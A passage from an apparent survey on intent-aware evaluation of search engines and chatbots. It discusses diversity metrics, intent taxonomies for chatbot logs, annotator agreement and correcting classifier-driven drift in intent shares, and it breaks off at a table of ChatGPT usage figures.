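where Jᵢ(k) is 1 if the page serves intent i and 0 if it doesn't, and cᵢ is the number of earlier pages that served the same intent. With α = 0.5, the first page for an intent earns 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. The evaluator divides each gain by log₂(k + 1), so that lower places count for less, adds up the results, and divides by the total for the best possible ordering.

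The discount comes from the possibility that assessors make mistakes. If a page marked as containing a fact really contains it with probability α, someone who has read that page still needs the fact with probability 1 − α. Repeated facts therefore get full credit when α is 0 and none when it is 1.

This choice can change which techniques look useful. Clarke and colleagues tested pseudo-relevance feedback, which uses the top results to expand the query and then searches again. It improved scores when repeats earned full credit, but showed no measured improvement at α = 0.5. They also acknowledge that repetition can help, since a second source may make a reader more confident in an answer.

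In its original form, α-nDCG treats all intents as equally likely and every page as either relevant or not. ERR-IA, the intent-aware version of expected reciprocal rank, allows for unequal intents and degrees of relevance. It assumes that people read down the list and stop at the first page that satisfies them. The score for intent i is

ERRᵢ = Σₖ (1/k) · Rᵢ(k) · Π_{j<k} (1 − Rᵢ(j))

where Rᵢ(k) is the probability that the page in place k satisfies someone with that intent. As in IA-Select, a page adds less when earlier pages have already satisfied most people with the same intent.

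*Evaluating Diversified Search Results Using Per-Intent Graded Relevance* (Sakai and Song, 2011) compares the other metrics with the D#-measures, which handle variety separately. A page's gain is its relevance to each intent multiplied by P(i|q), summed over the intents, with no discount for repeats. The evaluator adjusts the gains for position as usual, adds them up, and divides the total by that of one ideal list for the whole query. D#-nDCG is the average of this score and *intent recall*, the share of known intents that the list serves at all. A perfect list can therefore score 1, which is seldom possible with the intent-aware metrics because no single list is ideal for every intent.

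The table applies these metrics to three possible lists for "java", with α = 0.5 and every page satisfying half the people who have its intent:

| First ten results | AP-IA | α-nDCG | ERR-IA | D#-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten programming pages | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Nine programming pages, then one island page | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Programming and island pages alternating | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 |

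AP-IA gives its highest score to the list with nothing about the island. D#-nDCG gives its highest score to a list with a single island page in last place, because one page is enough for full intent recall and programming pages add more to the score in every other position. That list would fail anyone who wants the island but stops reading after five results. The other two metrics give their highest scores to lists that alternate between the two topics.

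Researchers often compare metrics by how reliably they find statistically significant differences between systems. By this standard, *Diversified Search Evaluation* found the D# approach better than ERR-IA on data from NTCIR-9, another shared evaluation. But a metric can separate systems reliably and still reward the wrong thing. Comparing its scores with people's preferences tests this more directly. Sakai describes a crowdsourced study in which intent recall alone predicted preferences between result lists as accurately as more elaborate metrics did, although the study treated each intent as a separate topic.

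These metrics also can't distinguish repetition from useful variety within one intent. *An In-depth Study on Diversity Evaluation* (Yu, Jatowt and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the query "harry potter". Someone interested in the films might want to know about both the cast and the music. If the intent is just "film", α-nDCG discounts a page about the music as much as a second page about the cast. Yu and colleagues address this by dividing intents into smaller ones, which makes the list of intents longer and harder to complete.

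### Missing intents and wrong weights

The organisers of the TREC 2009 diversity task fixed the intents before judging began. They used search logs to give each query between three and eight subtopics, 4.9 on average, and weighted them equally. Clarke and colleagues' overview of the task describes the subtopics as representative, not exhaustive, and roughly balanced in popularity, which partly justifies the equal weights.

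However, a page that served an unlisted subtopic earned no credit. Song and colleagues point out that the query "kcs" had no subtopic for King's College School. In their own collection of 50 queries, assessors used a tool that showed each page beside the intents already listed and let them add new ones. For "TREC", Wikipedia supplied four intents and the assessors added 20 more. One of these, the Tennessee Real Estate Commission, was the second most popular intent by clicks.

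The longer list of 24 intents may contain duplicates. It includes both "Text Retrieval Conference" and "Text Retrieval and Evaluation Conference", and two entries for the riding sport called TREC. If each pair is really one intent, equal weights count that intent twice.

Song and colleagues compared two search engines' first five results for "TREC", using either equal weights or their click-based probabilities. The only difference in relevant results was that Engine 1 also found the site of the Toronto Renewable Energy Co-operative. These are the AP-IA scores:

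| Intents listed | Weights | Engine 1 | Engine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Equal | 0.0102 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | Clicks | 0.0330 | 0.0330 |
| 24 | Equal | 0.0121 | 0.0017 |
| 24 | Clicks | 0.0231 | 0.0229 |

The extra page didn't affect the score with four intents. With 24 equally weighted intents, it made Engine 1 look seven times as good, though only about 0.1% of searchers wanted that page. The effect was so large because the collection had only one relevant page for the co-operative. Ranking it fourth gave an average precision of 0.25 for that intent, compared with 0.033 for the far more popular Texas Real Estate Commission, which had 30 relevant pages.

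Across all 50 queries, Engine 1 was slightly ahead on the first ten results with equal weights, but Engine 2 was significantly ahead with click weights.

To test rankings more generally, Song and colleagues created 100 artificial systems by shuffling the two engines' results. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Adding the missing intents changed the ranking a great deal with equal weights (tau = 0.179) and somewhat less with click weights (0.425), probably because many of the missing intents were rare. With the full list, switching between equal and click weights also changed the ranking a great deal (0.147). Rankings of real systems would probably be more stable, since random shuffles of the same pages differ only by chance.

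### One need, many wordings

Evaluations can also go wrong by testing only one wording of each need. In *User Variability and IR System Evaluation*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2015) wrote short stories to explain 180 information needs and asked crowd workers what they would type first. One story was about a friend in Britain who had started taking oestrogen. After cleaning, the data contained 7,969 queries from 98 workers, and 5,046 of those queries were distinct. When asked to find successful recycling projects, 11 people typed "successful recycling projects", but one typed "council website".

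Bailey and colleagues compared the effects of wording, topic and search system on four quality scores. Wording accounted for 53–59% of the variation that the other two factors left unexplained, and the system for 19–28%. This comparison exaggerates the importance of wording, because it included about 5,000 wordings and fewer than 150 systems. The study also counted unjudged pages as irrelevant, which penalised unusual wordings. But scores varied about as much between wordings on one system as they did between systems, so a test with one wording per need can easily favour the system that suits that wording.

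The same problem could affect chatbot benchmarks that use one prompt per task. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) defines understanding intent as giving the same distribution of responses to prompts with the same intent, and different distributions to prompts with different intents. A model that consistently misread every intent could still pass this test. The definition may also be too strict, because wording can reveal how much someone already knows, and a beginner and an expert with the same aim may need different explanations.

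### Telling chatbot judges what the user wanted

Many chatbot evaluations ask people or language models which of two replies is better, without telling them who asked the question or why. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 requests from five such test sets. GPT-4o classified 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete and only 2% as ambiguous, with some requests in more than one group.

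Three models agreed that 1,881 of the requests needed more context. The models then wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For someone asking if coffee is healthy, for example, one question was whether they have high blood pressure. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question, giving every request an invented but consistent background.

Malaviya and colleagues tested three pairs of models, all now long out of date, under three conditions. In the first, nobody saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it. In the third, both the judges and the models writing the replies saw it. Three people judged each of 100 requests per pair and condition, while five model judges covered the full set. The table gives the percentage of requests each model won, with ties making up the rest:

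| Pair and judges | No context | Judges only | Judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o v. Gemini 1.5 Flash, people | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| GPT-4o v. Gemini 1.5 Flash, model judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v. Llama 3.1 405B, people | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v. Llama 3.1 405B, model judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B v. Jamba 1.5 Large, people | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
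| Gemma 2 27B v. Jamba 1.5 Large, model judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Giving context only to the judges changed the winner for all three pairs when the judges were models, but for none when they were people. Human judges changed the winner for two pairs, but only when the chatbots had the context too. That condition tests whether a chatbot can use information about the user, which is a different skill from giving a good reply without it. Some human results are also very close. Gemini originally led GPT-4o by about 40 requests to 33, which could easily be chance.

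Context made the judges agree more often, but human agreement was still not far above chance. Malaviya and colleagues measured the share of judges who chose the majority verdict. For people, this rose from 66–71% without context to 74–76% when both judges and chatbots had it, and only the increase for Claude and Llama was statistically significant. Three people tossing coins to choose between two replies would score 75%, because at least two always agree. Allowing ties lowers that figure somewhat. The stronger evidence that context helped is that judges justified their choices by surface features, such as style or length, 5–7 percentage points less often.

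The method also doesn't weight backgrounds by how common they are, a concern search researchers learned to take seriously. Human checkers found about 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic, but a realistic background can still be rare. If GPT-4o assigns high blood pressure to half the hypothetical users asking about coffee, the evaluation will overstate how much a missing warning matters to actual users.

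Malaviya and colleagues came closer to reporting results by intent by having Gemini 1.5 Pro rate the same GPT-4o reply for different kinds of user. The replies seemed to best suit people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Gemini's ratings correlated moderately with human ratings for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28), so the income result is uncertain.

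More recent evaluations include the user's intent in the scoring instructions. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) uses a separate judge model to rate from 1 to 5 how well a reply meets the user's likely intent. The test covers 5,400 records across six models and three languages. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026) uses a similar score based on a stated or inferred intent. When the judge has to infer the intent, it may make the same mistake as the chatbot and give a high score to a reply the user didn't want.

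Other work adapts the test to the developer's purpose. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, which can assemble questions for someone evaluating an assistant for a Korean maths class. This makes the subject matter more relevant, but a judge still doesn't know whether a particular student wants the answer or help understanding the method. Shrivastava (2025), in *DICE*, argues more broadly that developers should evaluate models on qualities that matter to the people using them in a particular setting, but reports no experiments.

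### Scoring replies by intent

The search metrics can be adapted to chatbots with a fairly simple procedure. For each request, a developer would list the plausible intents and have judges score the same reply once for each intent, telling them which one to assume. The overall score is the sum of P(i|q) · r(q, y, i) over all the listed intents, where r is now the judge's score. The chatbot should see only what a real user would have told it, unless the developer wants to test how well it uses extra context.

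Judges should be able to add intents, as Song's assessors could, and someone should merge duplicates before calculating the average. The weights should come from users where possible. It also helps to recalculate the results with other plausible weights and to treat two systems as tied if small changes in the weights reverse their order. Testing each need with several real wordings would show whether one system's lead depends on a particular prompt.

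The discount for repetition in α-nDCG could be useful when a reply contains several suggestions. If someone asks for ten slogans, a second slogan built on the same pun could score half as much as the first. But the discount would be wrong for someone who has already chosen the pun and wants ten versions of it, so α has to depend on the intent too.

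## Building categories for chatbot conversations

None of Broder's three classes fits a request to shorten an email well, because the user isn't looking for a website, a fact or a download. In *AI in the Enterprise*, the study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, almost a quarter of 175,274 messages from one week in February 2026 were requests to edit existing text. Editing differs from writing something new because an edited email should keep the sender's meaning and voice. The study therefore has separate categories for refining, generating and summarising text.

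Chatbot users also make small talk, express feelings and tell the chatbot how to behave. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (TUNA; Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) has two main categories for these messages, out of six. "Social interaction" includes politeness and emotional expression. "Meta-conversation" includes giving the chatbot a persona, describing one's own situation and commenting on a reply. The other four are for seeking information, processing information, getting guidance or having a procedure carried out, and creating or changing content.

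### Asking a language model for categories

The quickest way to build a taxonomy is to give a language model some conversations and ask it for categories. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies* (2023), Shah, White and colleagues gave GPT-4 1,000 Bing Chat conversations and asked for a list of four to six categories with descriptions and examples. Two researchers merged three versions of the list into five categories: information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and leisure.

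Two annotators then tried the categories on ten conversations and agreed on only three. They did little better on ten more. They disagreed mainly because they guessed at why users had asked. For "Does the state of Washington have income tax?", one annotator chose "learning", although the user had only asked for a fact. The annotators discussed their disagreements, and GPT-4 added examples of what did not belong in each category. Disagreement then fell to 20%.

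The two annotators agreed on about 84% of 124 further conversations, and 13 of their 20 disagreements were between retrieval and learning. GPT-4 matched the majority label of three annotators on 77% of the conversations. In 12 of its 29 mismatches, it chose retrieval where people had chosen learning. The paper reports a kappa of 0.72 between GPT-4 and the majority, but the labels in its table give a kappa of about 0.66.

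Shah and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's labels were better than the human ones because they were based only on what the text showed and were similar across five runs (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several annotators, was 0.85). But nobody could ask the users which labels were right. The person who asked about Washington's income tax, for example, may have wanted to learn how state taxes work.

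Another procedure, TnT-LLM, is designed for much larger logs. Microsoft's *Semantic Telemetry* describes how a language model writes a short summary of each conversation. It then proposes categories from one batch of summaries, and updates and reviews them as it reads more. A model then uses the categories to label new conversations. Summaries make large logs manageable, but the categories can only reflect what the summaries include. If a summary records that someone asked about a drug's side effects but omits that they were frightened, the model is unlikely to propose a category for reassurance.

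#### The feedback loop

Shah and colleagues worried about a feedback loop when one model both creates the categories and applies them. For example, if the model doesn't recognise that some people want comfort, it creates no category for them and later labels their messages as requests for information. Hardly anything ends up under "other", so the categories look complete. A classifier trained on the labels then learns the same mistake.

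In the researchers' first study, human annotators applied the categories and could report any missing intent, but they found none. A second study, which compared Bing searches with Bing chats, had less thorough checks. GPT-4 proposed five categories from 500 search queries and 500 chat requests, then labelled the same 1,000 items and put none under "other". The researchers compared 100 of the labels with the definitions and accepted 95. GPT-4 then labelled 16,987 new items, again putting none under "other".

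The empty "other" category, which Shah and colleagues took as a sign that the taxonomy covered everything, looks more like a result of the feedback loop. The categories were advice, creation, information retrieval, learning and leisure, with none for reaching a particular site, even though nearly 2,000 of the new items were ordinary search queries. In the T-Online survey, 35% of searchers chose the navigational label. GPT-4 presumably put navigational queries under information retrieval, which it had defined as finding "existing information or answers on the internet". Anyone checking the label against that definition would probably accept it. Real logs also contain fragments that make no sense, and in Microsoft's workplace study about 8% of messages were classed as ambiguous or other.

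Using different models is only a partial remedy. Shah and colleagues repeated the first exercise with GPT-4 and two open models, Mistral and Hermes, running each ten times on random samples of the data. Each of the original five categories appeared in at least 25 of the 30 runs. However, every run used the same instructions, which the researchers had already refined with GPT-4, and produced exactly five categories. With so few categories, less common intents tend to drop out. Advice appeared in only nine runs, yet the second study's five categories included advice and left out problem solving.

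As a stronger check, people could read a random sample of messages and describe each user's aim in their own words before seeing the model's categories. Any description that fits none of the categories would suggest that one is missing.

### Coding conversations by hand

Shelby and colleagues built TUNA by hand. They argue that taxonomies made by models are too closely tied to one dataset and can miss behaviour that takes some interpretation to recognise, such as giving the chatbot a persona.

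The team worked with 1,193 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT. Three researchers read 400 of them, describing what users asked for and meeting every week to compare notes, and the first author read another 499. The team then searched earlier research for kinds of request that were rare in the sample and that a log-only method would have missed, such as identifying something whose name the user can't remember. The taxonomy divides its six main categories into 14 strategies and 57 types of request.

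To test TUNA, the first author labelled all 1,247 user messages in the remaining 294 conversations, using several labels where necessary, and needed no new main category or strategy. This is fairly good evidence that TUNA has no large gaps, since a sample of 294 would have only about a 5% chance of missing a strategy that appears in 1% of conversations (0.99²⁹⁴ ≈ 0.05). But TUNA includes a label for uninterpretable messages, which makes it easier to classify everything. The test also can't show whether someone who hadn't helped design the taxonomy would choose the same labels. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that some boundaries are subjective, such as the one between asking for an example and asking for creative writing.

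TUNA labels what a user visibly asks the chatbot to do, but not why. This should make it easier for annotators to agree, but it captures only part of the user's intent. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract may be deciding whether to sign it or looking for a way out of it, and the two summaries should emphasise different clauses.

Kilian and Elsweiler interviewed airport information clerks and based their categories on the task behind each question. One clerk explained that a caller who asks where the post office is will be satisfied with the terminal and hall, while someone at the desk needs more exact directions. The clerks could usually tell from the traveller's location which kind of answer was needed, but a chatbot may not have that information.

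The airport categories may also need extending for other subjects. Kilian and Elsweiler tried them on published requests about cooking and public welfare services. Many of the requests fitted, but a question about how long to cook lentils would need a new subcategory for required durations.

### Designing categories for one purpose

A developer with a narrower question can use a simpler scheme. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines what people ask chatbots that can search the web, and which replies they prefer. Three of the researchers described 100 English prompts in their own words and merged the descriptions into nine categories. Six cover information requests: factual lookup, information synthesis, analysis, recommendation, explanation and guidance. The rest are text processing, creative generation and "other". GPT-4.1 then labelled the full set of about 24,000 conversations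 for roughly $20.

These categories work less well for ordinary writing, such as a complaint to an airline. Text processing covers changes to existing text, and creative generation covers fiction, poetry, satire and other artistic writing, so a complaint written from scratch fits neither.

Miroyan and colleagues give each prompt a primary label and, if needed, a secondary one. A prompt asking which laptop to buy and how to set it up would get both "recommendation" and "guidance". But they also use the secondary label for ambiguous prompts, so a second label can mean either that the user had more than one aim or that the aim was unclear.

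Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used intent labels in *WILDSEEK* mainly to find requests for information, because they wanted to test how safely, fairly and reliably chatbots answer them. Their five labels are information seeking, content creation, coding, no request and not English. They then labelled 3,077 information-seeking queries by subject, such as health or personal finance, where a bad answer could do serious harm. They also labelled each query as *factoid* if a single verifiable source could answer it, or *analytical* if the answer needed reasoning, instructions or judgement.

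Ceron and colleagues trained a classifier for each facet and applied the classifiers to more than 1.8 million prompts. The classifiers reached macro-F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.83. Macro-F1 is the average, over all categories, of the agreement measure 2a / (2a + d) between the classifier and the human labels. Rare categories therefore count as much as common ones, but the average can hide weak results, such as the subject classifier's score of 0.72 on legal queries, compared with 0.87 on health queries.

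Microsoft's workplace study used TnT-LLM to derive part of its taxonomy from WildChat. Product managers supplied other categories that made the taxonomy relevant to office work, and the final list includes managing meetings, for example. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the workplace chats, so they refined the classifier's instructions on WildChat examples and could not check whether its labels were right for the workplace messages.

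A scheme this specific is hard to compare with others. To compare their results with published figures for ChatGPT, the Microsoft researchers had to match the two sets of categories by hand. For example, "analyze Excel data" became "technical help".

### Comparing the agreement figures

The published kappas come from very different tests:

| Scheme | Categories | Kappa | Who labelled what |
|---|---|---|---|
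| Shah and colleagues | 5 | 0.76 | Two annotators, 124 conversations, after practice and discussion |
| Miroyan and colleagues | 9 | 0.65 | The researchers, 100 prompts, primary labels only |
| Ceron and colleagues | 5 | 0.80 | Two of the researchers, 720 messages in four rounds |
| Kilian and Elsweiler | 20 | 0.84 | An outside assessor and the researchers, 147 requests |
| Shelby and colleagues | 57 | Not measured | One researcher, 1,247 messages |
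| *AI in the Enterprise* | Two levels | Not reported | A language model |

A scheme with 20 categories has the highest kappa, probably in part because Kilian and Elsweiler told their assessor what task each traveller was doing. The "not English" label, which describes a language rather than an aim and is easy to apply, may have raised the WILDSEEK figure. The WILDSEEK and Search Arena annotators had also written the definitions, so newcomers might agree less.

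Search Arena's reported kappa of 0.81 between GPT-4.1 and human annotators needs careful reading because, according to the appendix, it counts matches between their top two labels. Human annotators reached 0.79 with one another on the same measure, but 0.65 on primary labels alone. Two people who each picked two of the nine categories at random would share at least one 42% of the time, compared with 11% if they picked one each. The paper doesn't explain whether its kappa accounts for this higher chance of agreement. It also doesn't report how well GPT-4.1 matched people's primary labels, which a developer would need to know before using one label per prompt.

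### One conversation under two schemes

The next table applies the WILDSEEK and TUNA definitions to one user's messages in an invented conversation.

| Message | WILDSEEK | TUNA |
|---|---|---|
| "I missed my flight to Oslo." | No request | Meta-conversation (describing a situation) |
| "Summarise this refund policy", with the policy pasted in | Content creation | Information processing |
| "Write to the airline and ask for my money back." | Content creation | Content creation |
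| "That's too formal." | No request or content creation | Meta-conversation (commenting on a reply) |
| "Thanks. I've been in tears all day." | No request | Social interaction |

The two schemes clearly match on only one message. Their difference over the summary could distort comparisons between studies. WILDSEEK counts summaries as creating content and TUNA does not, so a study using WILDSEEK's labels could find more content creation than a study using TUNA even if users made the same requests in both.

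Under WILDSEEK's guidelines, the first message contains no request because the user only states a fact. Kilian and Elsweiler found that travellers often state a fact when they want help, and "I missed my flight" is one of their examples. They classify such statements under ways of handling a problem. WILDSEEK's rule suits its purpose because its judges need a clear request to score a reply against. But a developer who used the rule to filter training data for a general chatbot might discard the message that explains the user's other requests.

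The last message is hard to classify under other schemes too. Search Arena gives "Talk about something please" as an example of "other", a category partly for prompts without a meaningful intent. Shah's leisure category groups conversation with games, romantic stories and flirting. Neither category would show how often people turn to a chatbot when they are upset. Shelby and colleagues mention emotional dependence as a risk of chatbot use, and their social category at least lets researchers find such messages.

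### Labelling a message or a conversation

The traveller wanted a refund for most of the conversation but asked the chatbot to do several different things. A single label for the whole conversation would hide some of those requests, while separate labels for each message could lose the aim that connects them. The unit also affects the statistics. Suppose 90 conversations consist of one factual question each, and another ten contain 11 editing requests each:

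| What is counted | Factual questions | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 90% | 10% |
| Messages | 45% | 55% |

Both sets of percentages are correct. Messages are the better unit for deciding which replies to improve, because each message needs a reply. The number of conversations is closer to the number of times people used the chatbot.

Real logs are similarly uneven. The 899 conversations that Shelby and colleagues used to develop TUNA averaged 4.67 user messages, with a median of two, so a minority of long conversations supplied many of the messages. TUNA labels every user message, while Microsoft's intent labels come from one random message per conversation, which gives long conversations no more weight than short ones. Even if the categories are comparable, the shares from the two approaches aren't directly comparable.

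A whole conversation may need several labels. In a separate analysis, the Microsoft researchers matched 105,000 complete conversations to a US government list of 332 work activities. On average, a conversation matched 1.68 activities that the user was trying to carry out and 3.26 that the chatbot was performing. If a conversation matched several activities, each counted as an equal fraction, so that long conversations didn't dominate the totals. Separating the user's activities from the chatbot's is useful because they often differ. For example, a user may be preparing a budget while the chatbot is explaining a spreadsheet formula.

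Even a complete list of activities doesn't show when a user's goal changed, and students' goals often seemed to change in Wittig's study. Developers could record the action requested in each message and, separately, the user's current goal, which they would update when a message changes it. For the traveller, the goal might stay "get a refund" while the action changes from summarising to writing to revising.

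Annotators and classifiers should also be given the same amount of context. WILDSEEK's annotators could read earlier messages but not later ones, which matches what a chatbot has when it replies. But the classifier was given only one message. An annotator could use the earlier text to recognise "now in French" as a request for translation, while the classifier had only those three words. Microsoft's classifier was given other messages as context, though the paper doesn't specify whether they came before or after the one it labelled.

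### How fine the categories should be

Ceron and colleagues put learning and seeking advice in one category because both involve looking for information, and separating them would add "unnecessary fragmentation" to a study of broad patterns across several datasets. Shah's results give some support to larger categories. If Shah's annotators had treated retrieval and learning as one category, their agreement would have risen from 84% to 94%, and kappa from 0.76 to about 0.86. But that category would have contained about three quarters of the conversations.

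The reason to separate learning from advice is that they often call for different replies. Someone who wants to learn how mortgages work needs a general explanation, whereas someone asking whether to take out a particular mortgage needs a recommendation that considers their income and plans. A chatbot that distinguishes them can limit questions about personal circumstances to people who want advice.

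Search Arena's votes suggest that finer categories can make a practical difference. People generally preferred longer replies, but the effect was less than half as strong for factual lookups. They also tended to prefer replies with more citations, most strongly for analysis, while the effect was not statistically significant for guidance. WILDSEEK's labels couldn't reveal this difference because they would group a guidance question like "How do I install Docker on Ubuntu?" with an analysis question about the pros and cons of nuclear energy, calling both analytical. These findings are correlations based on GPT-4.1's labels, and citations may still have had an effect for guidance.

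Ceron and colleagues needed a finer distinction, between analytical and factoid queries. Without it, they could not have seen that the chatbots they tested mostly failed more often on analytical queries. But the distinction was hard to apply consistently. Three hired annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 on it, compared with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.80 for the researchers' five intent labels. Different people labelled the two facets, so the gap may not be entirely due to the categories. But it suggests that merging learning and advice moved some of the difficult decisions to another facet without removing them.

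Developers can merge fine labels later, but to split a broad category they have to read the messages again. It therefore makes sense to label a modest sample finely, then measure which categories annotators confuse and which distinctions change the best reply. If annotators confuse retrieval and learning too often, their labels may be too inconsistent to train a classifier, and one category may be enough for routine reporting. Advice may be worth keeping separate even if it is rare, because a general explanation may not help the user decide.

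## Keeping categories and proportions up to date

A chart of intent shares can change because users are asking for different things, because the categories no longer fit their requests, or because the labelling has changed. The chart may look the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different response:

| What changed | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More people ask for pictures after a better image model comes out | Improve the replies to those requests |
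| Fit of the categories | People ask a chatbot to edit text, and annotators with a taxonomy made for web searches call this "informational" | Revise the categories |
| Labelling | A new classifier puts more borderline requests under "advice" | Correct the figures |

*Taxonomy drift* is the loss of fit between a taxonomy and its requests as users, systems or labelling practices change.

### Why old search studies don't show a trend

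Lewandowski and colleagues collected the shares that several studies had reported for Broder's classes, including a 2006 study by Lewandowski alone. The table adds the results of the program that Jansen and colleagues ran on Dogpile queries, before and after they corrected for its errors:

| Study | Queries | Who or what chose the class | Informational | Navigational | Transactional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
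| Broder, survey | 3,190 from AltaVista | Users, with some estimates by Broder | 39% | 24.5% | 36% |
| Broder, log | 400 from AltaVista | Broder's reading of the query | 48% | 20% | 30% |
| Rose and Levinson (2004) | About 1,500 from AltaVista | People who could also see clicks | 61–63% | 11–15% | 21–27% |
| Lewandowski (2006) | 1,500 from three German engines | Two people who had to agree | 45% | 40% | 15% |
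| Jansen and colleagues | 1.5 million from Dogpile | A program | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| The same, corrected | As above | The program, adjusted | 65% | 15% | 20% |

Differences in method could account for much of the apparent doubling in the informational column over a few years. Broder's two figures come from the same search engine but differ by nine points, and correcting the errors of Jansen's program changes its figure by about 16 points.

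The samples also differ. Broder removed sexual and non-English queries from the log, Rose and Levinson used only the first query of each session, and Jansen's team removed queries that seemed to come from automated programs. The proportions also depend on how a study counts repeated queries. The 15 most common queries in a 2002 AltaVista log all looked navigational, so counting each distinct query once would give a smaller navigational share than counting every search.

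Figures can also change as one paper copies them from another. Lewandowski and colleagues list 1,000 queries for Broder's log study, but Broder inspected only 400 of them. Jansen and colleagues give the informational share in Broder's survey as 73%, although Broder's figure was 39%. The higher figure seems to include everyone who wasn't looking for a particular site, even people who wanted to buy or download something.

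### How a new classifier can create a trend

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 requests ask for advice. A classifier correctly identifies 160 of them (80%) but wrongly labels 80 of the other 800 (10%) as advice, so the reported share of advice requests is 24%. The developer then installs a new classifier that also identifies 160 correctly but mislabels 120 of the others (15%). The reported share rises to 28%, although the true share is still 20%.

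If p is the true share, s is the proportion of the category's members that the classifier finds, and f is the proportion of other requests that it wrongly includes, then

reported share = s · p + f · (1 − p)

and the true share is

p = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

For the two classifiers, this gives (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 and (0.28 − 0.15) / 0.65, both of which equal 20%. Each figure has to be corrected with the error rates of the classifier that produced it. Correcting the new figure with the old rates would give 26%, which would falsely indicate a rise.

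Jansen's correction was simpler. Of the 400 queries that people checked, the program had wrongly put 85 into the informational class and wrongly kept 17 out. The net excess was 68, or 17% of the sample, and subtracting this from 80.6% gives about 64%, which the paper rounds to 65%. This method works for a single date but can't safely correct later figures, because the number of mistakes depends on the mix of queries as well as on the program.

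Even the better formula needs a lot of hand-labelled data. With 400 hand-labelled requests, 80 of them asking for advice, the new classifier's corrected share would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than the false rise the correction is supposed to remove.

A developer can detect the problem with less work by running both classifiers on a fixed sample of, say, 10,000 old messages. The messages haven't changed, so if the advice share goes from 24% to 28%, the difference must come from the classifier. If the live chart jumped from 24% to 31% on the day of the switch, the new classifier would explain about four points of the rise, and the other three would have some other cause. This comparison needs no new hand labels, but it can't show which classifier is right.

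A fixed sample also can't show how well a classifier handles new wording. In *Place Value*, Saha Roy, Suresh and colleagues found that parts of search queries moved to different positions over four years, and that these shifts could predict changes in how people used those parts. A classifier relying on the old patterns could become less accurate even if no one changed it, so developers also need to hand-label some recent requests periodically.

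### When the same words come to mean something else

Sometimes a real change doesn't show up in the total shares, because people keep typing the same words with different aims. Dumais (2012), in *Temporal Dynamics and Information Retrieval*, gives the example of "U.S. Open", which calls for different results in June, during the golf tournament, and in September, during the tennis tournament. The categories still fit, but the query's intent distribution, P(i|q), has changed.

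In *Understanding Temporal Query Dynamics* (2011), Kulkarni, Teevan and colleagues studied how the intent behind search queries changes, using ten weeks of query logs, daily crawls of web pages and repeated relevance judgments by people. People who searched for "earthquake" wanted different pages before and after the earthquake in Haiti. A jump in a query's popularity could just mean that more people want the same thing, but they found that certain patterns of popularity were a good sign of changed intent when the content of the results had also changed.

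Whiting (2015), in *Temporal Dynamics in Information Retrieval*, measured how common such changes are for 90,161 ambiguous terms. Whiting had no long-term query log, so the study took the terms from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, treated each linked article as an intent, and used the article's page views in 2014 as a measure of its popularity. A change counted only if the order of the intents changed and more than 10% of the popularity moved between them:

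popularity moved = ½ Σᵢ |P_new(i) − P_old(i)|

If a term's three intents go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 35%, 45% and 20%, then 15% of the popularity has moved, calculated as ½ × (15 + 15 + 0), and the first two intents have swapped places in the ranking. About 30% of the terms had at least one such change from one month to the next.

Most terms changed at least once between weekdays and weekends. But there were about 100 of these comparisons in the year and only 11 between months, so random fluctuations had many more chances to be counted as changes. Still, some patterns are clearly real. People looking up "powerplay" mostly wanted an IBM product during the week and a lottery option at weekends, until a lottery rollover kept the lottery in first place all week. Page views are an imperfect substitute for searches. Whiting cites a study that found an average correlation of 0.45 between page views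 and Google search volume.

These shifts can also make an evaluation unfair. *The Impact of Temporal Intent Variability on Diversity Evaluation* (Zhou, Whiting and colleagues, 2013) points out that the usual metrics for diversified results treat the popularity of each intent as fixed. If the metric used weights from June, an engine that correctly put tennis first in September would lose points.

A search engine can learn from its users' behaviour that a query's meaning has shifted. *Adapting to the Shifting Intent of Search Queries* describes a system in which a classifier detects these shifts and an algorithm tries out results to learn which one now works best. Its example is "independence day", which can refer to the holiday or the film. A chatbot can't learn from its original training text which meaning became popular last week, but it can use today's date and recent requests. Developers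 should therefore update intent probabilities much more often than category definitions.

### What has changed in how people use ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, tracked messages from consumer accounts. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. A language model then classified the messages using written instructions and some of the earlier conversation, so no researcher read them. These are the estimated numbers of messages per day:

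| | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) |
| Not work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) |

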